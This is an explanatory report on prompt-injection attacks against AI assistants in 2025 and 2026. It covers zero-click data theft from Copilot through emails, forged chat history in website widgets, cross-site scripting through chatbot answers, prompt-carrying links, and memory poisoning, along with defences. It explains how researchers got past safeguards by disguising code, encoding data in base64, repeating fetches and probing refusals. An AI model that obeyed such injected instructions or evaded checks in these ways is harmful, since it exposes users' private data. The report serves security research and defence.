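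Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several more Copilot flaws that Rehberger reported to Microsoft in 2025. One let an attacker get data out through Copilot's preview of HTML pages, and another let an attack persist through its new memory feature. Microsoft patched these too. An attack called ShadowLeak used a similar email to target people who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's research agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that it succeeded every time in controlled tests. The agent contacted the attacker from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded the request.

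### ReLeak, December 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team became Cato AI Labs. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), which the team published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The email stayed in the inbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer an ordinary question. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the injection classifier failed again because the instructions looked like legitimate requests. Each attack then sent the data out by a different route.

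The first was an image address in Copilot's answer. The browser loaded the image through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose servers passed the request and the data on to the attacker. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) had described an attack in June that used a similar route but needed a click.

In the second attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file to OneDrive or SharePoint, containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background software processed the new file and followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the request arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, without anyone opening the file. The mechanism resembles Slack's link previews. The main difference is that the user might never learn that the link existed.

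The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter and needed no link. The interpreter runs Python programs that the model writes, for example to draw a chart. The programs run in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. Cato got around this restriction and had a program send the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft raised its severity score for this flaw from 7.4 to 8.6, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*.

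| Attack | What carried the data | What contacted the attacker | Browser's policy | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image address | Teams | Allowed Teams | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Image address | Bing | Allowed Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Link in a saved file | Microsoft's file processing | Did not apply | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Program | Code interpreter | Did not apply | 17 September 2026 |

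None of the three attacks used the Teams relay, which fits with Microsoft having closed it, but the general weakness behind it remained. Bing was already on the list of allowed image hosts that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone who checked that list for hosts that fetch other addresses had a reason to examine Bing. The file and code routes came with features that let Copilot do more than write an answer. A browser policy had no effect on them because the requests came from Microsoft's servers.

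Antipov describes how Cato's researchers found the flaws with help from AI agents, which they directed to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers could use the same method, and Microsoft could use it to test features before release. Agents that companies build in Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that these flaws affected those agents.

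Microsoft patched all three flaws on its servers, and its advisory again required nothing from customers. Cato knew of no real attacks. Cato's overall judgement was that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). It argues that Copilot still can't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three attacks. Cato sells security products for AI, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the evidence supports its claim about Microsoft's injection classifier.

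Microsoft's approach of using deterministic blocks to stop data from leaving is reasonable if no model can be trusted to ignore instructions in a stranger's email. ReLeak is embarrassing for Microsoft mainly because those blocks failed too, including a sandbox that Microsoft's own documentation described as cut off from the network.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes another escape from the same kind of sandbox that summer, by the security firm Rubrik. The attack started when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The document made Copilot run code, which escaped the sandbox and opened a channel to the attacker. The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's session, read Copilot's complete answers and decide what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's author had to guess in advance what would be worth stealing. Copilot had a check that refused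 suspicious-looking code, but the check judged code by its apparent purpose, so the researchers disguised theirs as a harmless performance test. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8.

### Defences and what they would have stopped

**Keeping outside mail out of the search** would have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks at the first step. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asks. An engineer who mostly asks about internal documents would hardly notice the change, but a salesperson's default answers would leave out mail from customers, which is their most useful mail. Attackers could also get around the rule. A hostile email forwarded by a colleague would count as internal, and a rule about mail would not stop an attack that arrives as a document, as ChatMate did.

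A less drastic rule would let Copilot read outside mail but not combine it with internal data in the same answer. Marek could have a supplier's email summarised. If the context also left out his earlier chats, it would contain nothing confidential for a hidden instruction in the email to expose. But he could not ask Copilot to compare the supplier's offer with his department's budget, which is the sort of task companies buy it for.

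**Provenance labels** could allow the restrictions to apply only when they are needed. Reddy and Gujral propose wrapping outside text in markers and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. Like role tags, these markers can't guarantee that the model will comply, so the label is more useful to the program around the model. Once an answer draws on an outside email, that program could show it as plain text, without images or links, and turn off file creation and code for the rest of the conversation. Marek would get his comparison with the budget but not a chart of it. This would have blocked all four routes in the table if Microsoft had applied the rule to every feature and kept the label when Copilot summarised or remembered the email.

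**Sensitivity labels** mark the data that an attacker might want to steal, rather than the text that an attacker might send. A company can label a file "highly confidential", for example, and configure Copilot not to process files with that label, so Copilot never reads the contents and can't leak them. But this protects only labelled data, and few people would think to label a login code or a frank message to a colleague. A company that labelled most of its files this way would also have little reason to pay for Copilot. Sensitivity labels are a sensible way to protect the few documents whose loss would be a disaster, but they don't stop the attack itself.

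**Blocking outside images** has little downside, since an answer to a work question seldom needs one. With the block in place, EchoLeak would have needed a click, and ReLeak's Bing route would have failed. The block has to cover images that come through an intermediary. Reddy and Gujral suggest an image server that accepts only signed addresses with an expiry time. Copilot's own software would sign the addresses of legitimate images. The model doesn't have the signing key, so any address it made up would fail the check, including one that contained a secret. This works only if the software never signs an address merely because the model wrote it.

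**Checking the allowed hosts** addresses the weakness that EchoLeak and ReLeak's first attack shared. For each host on the list, someone has to find out whether it runs a service that fetches web addresses it is given, and whether strangers can publish there. Entries that cover every subdomain make this very hard, because the number of allowed hosts grows whenever another team launches a service. A Content Security Policy can name a single host or a folder on it, so Copilot's page could have allowed a few folders of icons instead of all of Teams and SharePoint. The check needs repeating, and the tools Cato used to search for flaws would suit it.

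Asking the user for approval is less promising here. Reddy and Gujral propose a prompt that names the site Copilot is about to contact. In EchoLeak the browser contacted Teams, so unless the prompt also showed the address inside the request, Marek would have had to decide whether to approve a connection to Microsoft.

In a table comparing these and other defences, Reddy and Gujral predict that separating trusted from untrusted text would limit the injection but not prevent the final leak, and that a strict browser policy would do roughly the reverse. They ran no experiments, so these predictions are informed guesses. The table is also based on EchoLeak, and two of ReLeak's three routes did not involve the browser. Blocking those two requires file-processing software that doesn't follow links in documents Copilot has written, and a network barrier outside the code sandbox that stops even a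 program that breaks the sandbox's own rules.

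## Website chat widgets, from 2025

Anyone can type into the chat box on a company's website, usually without logging in. Copilot's attackers had to get an email into someone's mailbox and wait for that person to ask a question, but a website visitor talks to the model directly, through a front end that runs on the visitor's own computer. Researchers found widgets that let visitors rewrite the conversation history, ran the model's answers as code in other people's browsers, or accepted an email address as proof of identity. The thieves who attacked the chat company Drift in 2025 stole the credentials that connected Drift to its customers' systems, without having to deceive a model.

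### The history in the visitor's browser

A company adds a chat widget to its web pages with a script. The script draws the chat box and sends each message to a server belonging to either the company or the widget's vendor. The server adds the developer's instructions and any relevant text from the site, then calls the model. Many widgets can also pass a conversation to an employee, who reads the transcript in a staff console, usually another web page.

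The model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the widget has to supply them each time. Either the server or the company that runs the model can store them. Some widgets instead leave the history in the browser, which sends it back with every request. This saves the server some work, but visitors can edit the history before the browser sends it.

Suppose a visitor asks an online shop's chatbot for a discount, and it refuses. The browser will include that refusal in its next request. The visitor changes the refusal to a promise of 80% off and asks the chatbot to confirm the price. The model has no other record of the conversation, so it may well honour the promise.

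A widget that accepts whatever history the browser sends also accepts its role tags, so a visitor can label a message "system" (the developer's instructions) or "assistant" (the model's answers) instead of "user". Models give system messages extra authority, so a visitor's instructions can carry more weight when labelled "system".

### Forged history in 17 plugins

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, measured how common this flaw was in third-party plugins, the ready-made chatbots that many small businesses use. They searched the plugin marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't run reliably or couldn't use a site's own data, which left seven. They found ten more, which work on any website, through search engines and comparison articles.

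Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code, so the team could search for all 17 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team found one of the plugins on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 archive and on 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. It left out more expensive services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which it expected to have fewer of these problems.

Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites in the 2024 archive, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking whether anyone had changed it. Seven of them let a visitor forge both system and assistant messages, and the eighth allowed only forged assistant messages. None showed the forgeries in the site owner's dashboard. Only 125 of 200 sites in a spot check had a working chatbot, so at the rates the team measured, the eight plugins probably ran a little over 5,000 working chatbots.

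The researchers then tested 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin, asking each to reveal its developer's instructions. An ordinary request worked on 1% of them. Adding a forged system message raised this to 56%, and a forged assistant message to 55%. About three-quarters of the instructions were hardly secret because they were close to published templates, so the result matters more as evidence that visitors could override them.

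The team also built its own chatbot, a sales assistant for water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried three attacks, ten times in each configuration. The first was to reveal the instructions, and the second was to write computer code, which would let strangers use the model at the site owner's expense. In the third, the chatbot had a tool for notifying staff on Slack when a visitor mentioned certain topics, and the attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads. These are the average success rates when the instructions told the chatbot to refuse unrelated tasks:

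| Attack | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the instructions | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Write code | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | 40% | 67% | 38% |

Kaya and colleagues found that forged messages were three to eight times as effective as ordinary ones at producing unintended behaviour such as writing code. The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because only OpenAI's models accepted extra system messages. The averages for the Slack tool also hide large differences between models. In this configuration, an ordinary message never worked on OpenAI's models but always worked on Google's, so forging gave an attacker no advantage on Google's. Companies have since replaced all 11 models, so the exact rates are dated, but newer models still can't detect from the text alone whether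 the browser has changed the history.

Instructions that specifically banned coding reduced the success of forged system messages in the coding attack from 62% to 24%. The Slack tool had no such protection, because its own instructions contained no similar limits. When the researchers had a model add explicit rules to the tool's instructions, such as using only the configured channel, attack success fell by 40 to 75%. Ordinary code could enforce the channel rule completely by fixing the channel in advance, so the model never chooses it.

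### Storing or signing the history

The simplest way to prevent forged chat history is to store the history on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and a conversation number, and the server always gives that message the user role. The server also has to check that the conversation belongs to the visitor, or someone who guesses another number might be able to continue a stranger's chat.

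Kaya and colleagues suggest digital signatures as an alternative for widgets that leave the history in the browser. The details matter, because a signature on each message's text alone would let a visitor rearrange genuine messages or move them between conversations. One way to prevent this is to compute a tag for each message with the kind of keyed hash that Slack uses for its requests:

$$t_i = \text{HMAC}_K(c, i, r_i, m_i, t_{i-1})$$

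Here $K$ is a secret key that never leaves the server, $c$ identifies the conversation, and $r_i$ and $m_i$ are the role and text of message $i$. Each tag also covers the one before it, so the visitor can't edit, insert or reorder messages without the key. They can still delete the last few messages and continue from an earlier point, because the remaining tags are still valid. To prevent that, the server would have to remember how far each conversation had got, and it might as well store the whole history.

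With either method, a visitor can still type a malicious request, which the server will store or sign as a user message. But the visitor can't use the other two roles, and in the study this stopped the first two attacks almost completely when the chatbot had firm instructions.

The team reported the flaw to all eight plugin developers in October 2024. The developer of the most popular plugin moved its chat history to the server by December. Another developer acknowledged the problem but added only a warning in the logs, to avoid breaking features that relied on changing messages. The other six hadn't fixed it when the study appeared. In the April 2025 archive, about 5,700 websites used one of the seven plugins that were still vulnerable.

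### Eurostar checked only the last message

Large companies made similar mistakes. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published details of flaws in the website chatbot of Eurostar, the Channel Tunnel train operator. Hackaday (2026) explains that the browser sent the whole conversation with each request, but the guardrails meant to block unsuitable messages checked only the newest one. A visitor could put a forbidden request in an earlier message and end with a harmless one. According to hapticpaper's *Eurostar AI vulnerability* (2026), a brief summary of the findings, Eurostar used signatures but verified only the latest message.

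Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that researchers at Pen Test Partners got Eurostar's chatbot to reveal its instructions and the name of its model. CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists two other flaws. The widget rendered web code from the chatbot's answers, which let visitors run scripts in their own chat window, and it didn't properly verify the numbers that identified conversations and messages. Eurostar had fixed all of these flaws before Pen Test Partners published. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Pen Test Partners also alleged that Eurostar had suggested the security firm's attempts to report the flaws were blackmail.

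The developer mldangelo objected that Pen Test Partners had not shown access to anyone else's data, an attack on another user or any other concrete harm. That is a fair description of the evidence. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that customer information remained behind a login, so a visitor who took control of the chatbot could steal little.

The flaws would have become serious if Eurostar had later given the chatbot access to bookings, and widgets gain such abilities quickly. The most popular plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the team found 144 chatbots that used them, including 42 with tools that their sites' own developers built.

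### Customer reviews as instructions

A visitor can also attack other visitors by writing something that the chatbot will read later. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy text from the website for the chatbot to use in its answers, and none of these tools separated the shop's own words from customers' reviews and comments. Kaya and colleagues examined 100 shops that used one plugin. Thirty-six displayed reviews or comments on their product pages, and the chatbots at 13 of those shops could repeat details from them. This showed that strangers' text reached the model, but the researchers planted nothing on these sites, so they did not show that an attack would have worked.

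Seven plugins made the problem worse by giving the copied text the system role, as if the developer had written it. Only one used the tool role, which models are trained to give the least priority. In the team's own shop, a malicious review told the chatbot to search for a rival brand of water bottle and show the results to the next customer who asked about the product. With firm instructions, the attack worked 35% of the time when the plugin added the page text to the system prompt, and 6% of the time when it used the tool role. Some of the larger models were especially vulnerable to text in the system prompt, perhaps because they were better at following instructions there.

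The remaining 6% is too much for a busy shop, so the team also built a program that uses a model to find the parts of a page where customers write. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, and it cost about five cents a page. A developer can then leave those parts out. A shop that marks customer reviews in its own database doesn't need the program, since it already knows who wrote them. The paper's reviewers noted that nobody had tested the team's defences against attackers who knew about them.

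### Lenovo's Lena and the support console

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (August 2025) described an attack that passed from a visitor's chat into an employee's browser. Lena, the customer service chatbot on Lenovo's website, used OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers asked it for a laptop's specifications and told it to answer in HTML with an image at the end.

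The image didn't exist, and the HTML contained a command for the browser to run when it failed to load. The command sent the browser's cookies to the researchers' server. Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser, and one of them often proves that the user has logged in. An attack is called cross-site scripting when the attacker's text runs as a program in someone else's browser, as it did here. In the 2023 leaks from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, the stolen data was sent in the image's address instead.

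Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history. If the visitor then asked for a human, the support agent's browser loaded the conversation and ran the command again, this time with the agent's cookies. Cybernews warned that an attacker could use them to log in to the support system as that agent, without a password, and perhaps read other customers' chats. The researchers also thought it might be possible to run commands on Lenovo's computers, but didn't try. Lenovo told Security Boulevard that it had assessed the risk and taken corrective action (*Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In*, 2025).

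Web developers have long had a reliable remedy for this, called output encoding. Before displaying text, the program replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML:

```
The model writes:          <b>In stock</b>
Without encoding:          In stock       (in bold)
The encoded version:       &lt;b&gt;In stock&lt;/b&gt;
What the reader then sees: <b>In stock</b>
```

Encoding a chatbot's answers makes the browser display any code in them instead of running it. This doesn't depend on what the model writes, so prompt injection can't weaken it. But every page that shows the conversation must encode the answers, including the staff console, whose developers may trust them as the company's own text. A widget that needs bold type or lists can allow a few harmless kinds of formatting and encode the rest.

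Cybernews also recommended limiting the characters that visitors can type, but a case from a year later shows why that is much less dependable. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the same flaw in the assistant at the research firm's own bank. The researchers wanted to plant the attack in the reference text of a bank transfer, where European payment rules forbid angle brackets. They wrote the code with substitutes for the forbidden characters and asked the model to convert them. When a customer asked the assistant for this month's transactions, the attacker's code could then run in the customer's logged-in banking session.

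The researchers didn't fully demonstrate the attack by transfer alone, because they repeated some of the instructions in the victim's question to avoid sending many suspicious payments through a live bank. A second version hid the instructions in white text in a PDF invoice, and the victim had to upload the file and ask the assistant to add the payee. The bank's filter blocked one well-known form of script but let a rarer one through. The bank also had no Content Security Policy, which could have stopped the page from loading the attacker's program. It fixed the flaw within three hours of acknowledging the report, after which the assistant's answers seemed to be encoded every time.

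### ServiceNow accepted an email address as identity

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support requests, staff accounts and other internal work. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, originally worked much like Alexa. It matched each message to a topic, which is a fixed procedure, such as a password reset, written by a developer. Employees can also reach Virtual Agent from Slack or Teams, through a connection that must identify the employee to ServiceNow.

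In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that ServiceNow's newer connections for AI agents all used the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any company's Virtual Agent. The connections then needed only an email address to link the sender to an employee's account, with no password or second proof of identity, such as a code from an app.

On its own, this flaw mostly let an attacker send messages to support staff in someone else's name. It became much more dangerous because Virtual Agent also had a hidden topic that could start AI agents. ServiceNow had supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any database table. Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full administrative rights.

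The agent did ask for confirmation before each step. ServiceNow sent the question to an address that Costello couldn't read, but he only had to wait about ten seconds and send a message telling the agent to proceed. The Echo had the same weakness when it accepted a "yes" from its own loudspeaker.

ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the example agent within a week. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports no known attacks. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The main fault was an ordinary login flaw, but the agent let an impostor do far more than a fixed list of topics would have.

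AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a connection links someone to an account. That check would have stopped this attack at the start. Changing the secret alone is not enough, because anyone who steals the new one could again claim to be any employee.

A public widget should require customers to log in before the chatbot reads or changes anything in their accounts. The program should then take the customer's identity from the login, not the conversation. For example, when a customer looks up an order, the model can supply the order number while the server adds the customer's account and rejects orders that belong to someone else. Because the server sets the account, manipulating the model can't change it.

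This makes support less convenient for people who have lost access to their accounts, who often need help most. Account recovery is also where a chatbot's mistakes do the most harm. Positive Security cites a June 2026 Krebs on Security report about hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, and warns that an attacker may be able to have someone's password reset link sent to a different email address just by asking. A bot that handles such requests should send the link only to an address already on the account.

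### Salesloft Drift and the stolen tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, deals and support cases. For each connection, Drift's servers held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service use another without a password.

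According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. It also reports that tokens for Drift's email feature gave access to a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

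The attack did not use the chat box or the model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers who connected Drift to Salesforce made the safety of their own records depend on Salesloft's cloud. Yet most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app in Salesforce.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesloft replaced its credentials, shortened login sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges.

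Short-lived access tokens would have given limited protection. The intruder also stole refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News, and a service uses these to get a new access token when the old one expires. Even without refresh tokens, an intruder who stayed inside Drift's systems could have taken each new access token as it arrived. Expiry times are most useful against an intruder who copies a token once and leaves. Accepting tokens only from Drift's known internet addresses could have blocked the intruder's own computers. Salesloft published those addresses so that customers could look for suspicious connections.

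Narrow permissions limit the damage however long a token lasts. A widget that records new sales contacts may need to create entries in Salesforce, but it rarely needs to read every old support case. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and judged that this had significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Without that connection, salespeople have to move information between the two systems some other way. Companies can also keep passwords and keys out of support cases, since the intruder was looking for those.

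### Separating public and staff agents

A public chatbot is easier to protect if it has its own tools and credentials and can't start the agents that employees use. AppOmni found that ServiceNow's Virtual Agent could start the example agent as long as it was active and the user had the necessary permissions. Customers hadn't made that agent available in any chat channel, so they might have thought it was separate from the chatbot. Switching off unused agents therefore adds protection, and ServiceNow's management tools can list those idle for more than 90 days.

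Separation can also fail when a public conversation reaches staff. Code in Lena's answer ran in the support console, and the Slack tool in Kaya and colleagues' experiments could put a stranger's link in a company's main channel, where employees would have little reason to distrust it. Staff should therefore receive the visitor's messages and the chatbot's answers as plain text, marked as coming from outside. If a staff agent summarises the transcript, it should do so without access to other customers' records, because the visitor may have written their messages to manipulate that agent.

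Keeping untrusted text away from account tools is harder when a company wants one assistant to answer general questions, check orders and issue refunds. The company can still use one chat box with separate agents behind it. The public agent would read only product pages and help articles, and the server would pass customers to an agent with account tools after they logged in. The second agent shouldn't automatically receive the earlier conversation, which may include text from a malicious review. It could start with only a short request type, such as "refund for an order", though it would then have to ask the customer to repeat some details.

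## Links that fill in the prompt, from 2025

A login shows which account a request comes from, but not who wrote it. Many AI assistants accept a question inside a web link, and in 2025 researchers began to report that some ran the question as soon as the link opened. One click could therefore put a stranger's instructions into a signed-in user's session. In several demonstrations, the assistant then searched the user's email and sent what it found to the researchers' server.

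### A question inside a web address

A web address can carry extra information after a question mark. Search engines have long used a parameter called `q` for this, and the assistants copied them:

```
https://assistant.example/?q=What%20is%20the%20capital%20of%20Peru
```

Here `%20` stands for a space. The page copies the question from the address into the chat box as a prefilled prompt. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept such links. Some people use them to make an assistant their browser's search engine, so that whatever they type in the search bar goes into a chat. Jeloudev (2025), in *Copilot Web App*, complained that this had stopped working because Copilot no longer filled the box. Websites also use prefilled prompts for "Summarize with AI" buttons.

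Suppose Marek clicks such a link in a supplier's newsletter. His browser opens the assistant and sends the cookie that proves he has logged in, as it would on any visit. If the assistant runs the prompt automatically, it treats the click as if Marek had typed the supplier's text himself, as the security researcher Olejnik explains. The model also has access to any accounts Marek has connected.

Cross-site request forgery is a similar problem, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The usual defence is to accept only requests that start on the site's own pages. An assistant can't simply do the same, because links that prefill a prompt are meant to work from outside its own pages.

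Labelling retrieved content doesn't help either. A label can mark an email as coming from outside the company, but text from a link enters through the user's own channel and is tagged as the user's. Even a model that obeyed role tags perfectly would therefore follow it. The front end wrongly attributes the text to the user, even though it received the text from the link's address and not the keyboard.

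### ChatGPT and Perplexity

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that ChatGPT submitted the question in a link's `q` parameter without asking for confirmation. Other parameters in the same link could choose the model and turn on web search. The question could tell ChatGPT to save something to its memory, or it could be a harmless-looking request to summarise a web page where the attacker had hidden the real instructions.

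Tenable, a security firm, reported the flaw on 15 April 2025. OpenAI had released a fix to all users by 30 April, but Tenable found a week later that the problem persisted. In July OpenAI said it had used Sec-Fetch-Site, a browser header that indicates where a request began, to restrict automatic submission. The header distinguishes a link on another website from an address the user typed, so the assistant can still immediately run a question from the search bar. The check may be weaker for a link in a desktop email program, which the browser may label the same way as a typed address.

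The security firm LayerX found a similar flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. The attack used a link containing an instruction and a parameter called `collection`. An unrecognised value for this parameter made the assistant search its memory of the user instead of the web. Perplexity normally kept sensitive memories separate from page content, but this did not protect them when the instruction came from the link's address.

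Perplexity also checked outgoing data for sensitive information. LayerX got past the check by having the assistant write the data in base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. LayerX stole emails and calendar invitations in its tests, but gave no success rates. When LayerX reported the flaw in late August 2025, Perplexity saw no security threat and marked the report "Not Applicable", which is hard to reconcile with the demonstrations.

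### Reprompt and the second request

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Copilot ran a link's prompt immediately, but it had two safeguards against leaks. It usually refused to fetch a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before fetching it.

The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle that Copilot could solve only by opening the address. The second safeguard applied only to the first fetch, so they told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but left it in on the second. Varonis, a data security company, suspects that Microsoft limited the second safeguard to keep Copilot fast.

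The attacker's server could also answer each fetch with another instruction. In the demonstration, it asked for the user's time, then their location, then everything Copilot had learned about them, and finally a summary of their last conversation. Someone who inspected the link would see how the attack started but not what it would steal. Closing the Copilot tab didn't stop the attack. The later instructions arrived in fetched pages, so labels on retrieved content could have helped at that stage.

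The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

### SearchLeak and the streaming race

In June 2026 Varonis disclosed that prefilled prompts also ran automatically in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search, which searches an employee's mail, calendar and files. In the SearchLeak attack, a link contained a prompt instructing Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Subject lines are often useful to a thief because many services put login codes in them.

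Microsoft had anticipated images in Copilot's answers. Its front end wrapped each answer in a code block, which makes a browser display HTML as text instead of rendering it. But Copilot streams its answers, showing the words as the model produces them, and the front end added the code block only once the answer was complete.

```
Time  Model                Browser             Attacker's server  Cleaning step
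1     starts the answer    shows first words                      waits
2     writes an image tag  requests the image                     waits
3     writes the rest      shows the rest      logs the title     waits
4     finishes                                                    turns tag into text
```

The title might reach the attacker slightly earlier or later than the third row, but the browser sends its request as soon as it draws the image. Nothing the front end does in the fourth row can call that request back. (The page's security policy allowed images from Bing, which passed the request on, as Teams did in EchoLeak.)

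Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the page renders it. This takes care because a tag can arrive in pieces. If one piece ends in `<im` and the next starts with `g`, a filter that checks each piece separately may miss the tag. Output encoding, which would also have protected Lenovo's support console, avoids this problem because it replaces each special character as it arrives. The front end could also clean the whole answer before showing any of it, but then the user would wait longer to see anything.

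### Why SearchLeak has two scores

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database shows 7.5. The two disagree only about whether the victim has to do anything. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the score for a flaw like this is the sum of an impact part $I$ and an exploitability part $E$, rounded up to one decimal place:

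$$I = 6.42 \times 0.56 \approx 3.60$$

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times u \approx 4.57u$$

The 0.56 stands for a serious loss of confidentiality. The three fixed factors in $E$ describe an attack that works over a network, is easy to carry out and requires no account. The last factor, $u$, is 0.62 if the victim must take part and 0.85 if not. The sums are 6.43 and 7.48, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

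Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) says that the victim must take part, which fits an attack that needs a click. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a vulnerability tracker's entry, shows that on 8 June, a week before Varonis published the details, the US database recorded that the victim did not have to take part. The official description at the time mentioned neither a link nor a click, so the database's analysts may have assumed that the attack needed neither. Microsoft's score fits the attack better, although Microsoft also rated the flaw "Critical" on its own separate scale.

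### CoSnitch and the forgotten switch

Varonis reported another flaw in Copilot Personal in December 2025. By then, a link with only the `q` parameter would fill in the prompt, but the user still had to press Enter to run it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) found that adding a second, undocumented parameter made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded.

The researchers learned about this parameter by asking Copilot why a prompt could not run by itself. They followed up on each refusal until one of the explanations included the parameter's name and how Microsoft had disabled it. A model can easily be wrong about its own software, so they built the link to check, and it worked. Microsoft had adopted the safer default but left in a switch that overrode it.

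The prompt could make Copilot search any service the victim had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The attack could then encode the data and have Copilot fetch an address that included it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026, eight months after the report, and Varonis knew of no real attacks. United Nations University gives its severity as 8.8.

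The same disclosure showed how an attacker could change Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. Varonis demonstrated this with hidden text on a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise, though an automatically run prompt could have done it too. In one example, the saved text made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. Copilot's memories had no expiry date and remained after the user changed their password or logged out.

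### Companies that ask to be remembered

Businesses were already using links to try to change what AI assistants remembered. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that attempted this. Most told the assistant to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some contained whole paragraphs of advertising. The companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor. Free software made it easy to add buttons with these links.

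Microsoft counted attempts, not memories that assistants saved. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours people had reported in Copilot. The figures therefore show that the practice was fairly common, but not how well it worked. If it worked, Marek might ask for a comparison of hosting suppliers months later and get a recommendation that one of those suppliers had written.

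Memory also makes a stranger's text harder to trace. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, found that ChatGPT added a user's memories to its system prompt. A sentence could therefore start in a stranger's link, be treated as the user's request and end up alongside OpenAI's instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of these attacks, gives the example of a web page telling an agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. In another example, the agent saves a false exemption when the user answers "yes" to an unrelated question.

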